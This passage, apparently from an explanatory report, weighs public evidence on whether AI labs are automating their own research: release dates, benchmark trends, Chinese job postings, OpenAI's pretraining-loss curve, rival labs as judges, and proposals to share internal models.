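| Computing prices | Rents rise although chipmakers are delivering more chips | More demand from customers |

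### Release dates and benchmark scores

Anyone can collect release dates, but they are easy to misread. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, OpenAI's records from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 came 55 to 65 days apart. The next one, GPT-5.4 Pro, came after 28 days. That apparent speedup depends on counting GPT-5.3 Codex, which beat the previous record by only about one point, well within the margin of error. Without it, the gap before GPT-5.4 Pro was 84 days, the longest of the series. A lab also chooses its release dates for commercial reasons, and may have used a model internally for weeks beforehand.

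Benchmark trends are better evidence that the pace of progress has changed, but weak evidence of why. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Automated research was probably not the cause, because coding agents were then too weak to do much research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

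In a related analysis, Epoch AI found this acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth was a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Progress on it did not speed up, possibly because labs had not focused their recent training on that kind of task.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread that began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's more recent acceleration may also have come from reinforcement learning, with the large gain arriving a year later than OpenAI's. OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. If automated research caused the later speedup, one might expect OpenAI to show it too. METR, working inside Anthropic, thought AI was the main reason the faster pace had lasted, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Outsiders can't settle nostalgebraist's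 objection, though they can raise it from public scores.

The apparent trend also depends on which model is fitted to the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and finds that a single jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the points quite well. Future trends may be even harder to read. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

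### A warning to investors

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a statement from Anthropic's S-1, the document that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

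A filing deserves more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over a misleading filing. But fear of lawsuits also leads companies to warn about dangers that may never occur, and the phrase "may imminently" commits Anthropic to very little. A lab that doesn't sell securities to the public may not have to file anything.

Cotra also estimates what such a doubling would mean for the staff. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

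labour speed-up ≈ (2 to 3)² ≈ 4 to 9

Cotra raises this figure to perhaps ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each later one takes more work. The estimate is very uncertain, and it assumes that AI caused the doubling, which nostalgebraist disputes. If it is roughly right, it should worry anyone interested in whether humans direct the research, because researchers who still read at their old speed may be producing as much as they would if they thought and read ten times faster.

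### What 1,604 job advertisements can show

A lab that publishes no automation figures and admits no evaluators still has to recruit. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Cheryl Wu, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho collected 1,604 job postings from six major Chinese firms to work out their strategies. They found that the firms, like their American counterparts, do not all have the same strategy and have distinct "personalities". Outsiders often discuss these companies' plans as if they were one national programme, so the differences are useful to know.

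A single collection of job advertisements shows where firms want to invest, but detecting a change in how they do research would require repeating the collection every few months and sorting the postings by the same rules. Even then, the counts for each firm would be small, because the sample averages only about 267 postings per firm. If 13 of one firm's postings asked for experience in supervising agents and 20 did half a year later, that would be a rise of more than half, but a difference of seven postings could easily be chance.

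Job advertisements also don't show whether a firm hired the people it wanted or what authority they got. Someone hired to "lead a team of research agents" could question every result or approve summaries with little scrutiny. A firm that wanted to hide an automated project could staff it from within, without advertising. And if a regulator started to treat certain phrases as signs of automation, recruiters would stop using them.

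This kind of inference therefore falls well short of showing who directs the research. A foreign government can use it to learn which firms are building up which kinds of work, and perhaps to decide which firms to ask about first.

### A sevenfold acceleration

The best public evidence so far comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, accepting that competitors would get a clearer view of where the company stood.

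To measure loss, researchers give a model text that it did not see in training and record how probable it considered each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": after the first three words, what probability did the model give to "chocolate"? Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

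loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, its loss on them is:

(0.105 + 0.693 + 1.386) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.73

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, the loss a model would have if it gave every correct token a probability of one half.

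METR's estimate comes from Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. METR plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. It left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and 0.156 a year after it:

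0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

The typical probability that the models gave to the correct token had been rising by about 2 percent a year, and then rose at a rate of about 17 percent a year.

The ratio is large partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. If loss had fallen twice as fast in those years, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of about 3.5 times. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way, that the held-out sample is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, and the small sample seems unlikely to explain a fall this steep.

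Loss and ability also don't always change together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss showed a sharp bend while two capability indices showed none. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output.

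### Four explanations for one curve

Automated research is an obvious possible cause of the bend, but its timing fits the later models better. OpenAI's agents did far more work in 2026 than before, but their total running time was below its staff's working time until June. Large training runs take three or four months by the usual outside estimates, so much of the research behind a model released in February must have been done in 2025.

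The improvement may also come from more computing power. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation instead of dates, because readers otherwise can't separate better methods from bigger runs. Even that chart might not separate them cleanly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. In that case, a lab that scaled up would get a large gain from an idea its staff might have had years earlier.

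Better data could have the same effect, for example if the duplicate-code filter worked. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much data has mattered by training small models on every combination of year-by-year public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Training became 12 times as efficient with better data and 3.7 times as efficient with better designs. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so the proportions may be quite different at OpenAI. Also, a model trained on more code of the kind OpenAI writes would predict the company's test sample better without improving as much elsewhere.

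Finally, people may have made the discoveries. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used its spare computing power. gw cites OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw considers this the explanation that others must improve on, but doesn't claim it is certain. Unlike automation alone, it accounts for both the flat years and the date of the bend.

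All four could be partly right, and OpenAI could separate some of them. It could train a model with last year's methods and this year's computing power, then swap in the new data, and publish how much of the improvement each step reproduced. The rest would be due to new methods, but the results still wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had thought of those methods, or who decided to use them.

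Public contests sometimes let outsiders see whether an idea came from a human or an AI agent. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, and 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026. METR's *Notes* include an attempt to sort those contributions into human and agent work. This sorting is a good model for the kind of log a lab could keep. But the speedrun record includes only ideas that worked, and methods that speed up training for a tiny model may not help with a huge one.

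### Can a rival be a fair judge?

Rival labs can interpret this evidence better than other outsiders. Their researchers train similar models, know roughly what a given gain should require, and may have worked at the company they are judging. A former employee may know which reviews people took seriously, although confidentiality agreements limit what they can share and their knowledge quickly goes out of date. Someone who left Anthropic in February 2026, for example, would by August have missed almost the whole rise in its automation index.

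Rivals also profit when a competitor has to stop, and the argument over OpenAI's loss figures shows how that complicates even a technical point. Pachocki had proposed loss as one basis for common limits on development. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 7, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 14:

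7 ÷ 10 = 0.70

7 ÷ 14 = 0.50

A naive comparison would make the second company seem much closer to a limit, or already past it. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely fix this. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim complained that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

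Anthropic also had a stake in the matter when it replied. Kaplan listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, and Lorica singles out two of the problems he raised: labs would have an incentive to push reinforcement learning harder, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Anthropic might have made these points just to avoid a limit that would restrict it first. But anyone can assess an argument without trusting the person who makes it, so the best way to use a rival's expertise is to assess its arguments. A claim such as "our competitor's staff no longer read the code" depends on trusting the rival, so a regulator should treat it as a tip to check against records.

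Rival labs are more believable when they disclose something their competitors can use. OpenAI's curve revealed its position to competitors, and twelve days later Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's. Neither curve shows who directs the research, but the exchange suggests that one lab's disclosure can prompt another's without a law requiring it. Labs could try disclosing their median review times in the same way.

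### Making labs share their internal models

A more radical proposal, internal model transparency, would require any lab that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at competing labs. Its main purpose is to weaken the race to automate research. If a lab's best research model also helped its rivals, the lab would gain less from building it and might leave others to pay for the work. Rivals and independent evaluators could also test models that no outsider sees today, such as those behind the Hugging Face incident.

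Checking labs this way is attractive because competitors would have the skill and motive to find faults, and they could learn directly how much of their own research the model can do. That would be a much better guide to possible automation than advertisements or release dates.

However, sharing models would have serious drawbacks. Lagging labs would catch up, so the field would probably move faster at first, and labs would still want strong coding models because customers pay for them. Sharing would also give more people access to dangerous models. A duty to serve GPT-6 Astra to several competitors would have undercut the security restrictions that OpenAI placed on it in August. Companies already guard this kind of access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI staff had used Anthropic's coding tool.

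A lab could also comply in name only, by charging an absurd price or serving a slightly weaker version of the model. Suppose the model solves 65 percent of a set of research tasks inside the company but 60 percent when rivals use it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a tester would need about 1,500 independent attempts on each version. Rivals can run the attempts on the version they receive, but somebody with inside access has to run those on the internal version.

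An evaluator could instead take a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and confirm that both services load the same file. The lab's own researchers might still have a better research agent than rivals using the same model, because they can give it more time to reason, better tools and years of internal documents. The fingerprint also wouldn't show whether the lab had a second, undeclared model, so inspectors would still need to account for the lab's chips.

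Even perfect sharing would show only what the agents can do. A competitor could learn that a model can design, run and interpret a month of experiments without learning whether anyone at the lab that built it reads the results.
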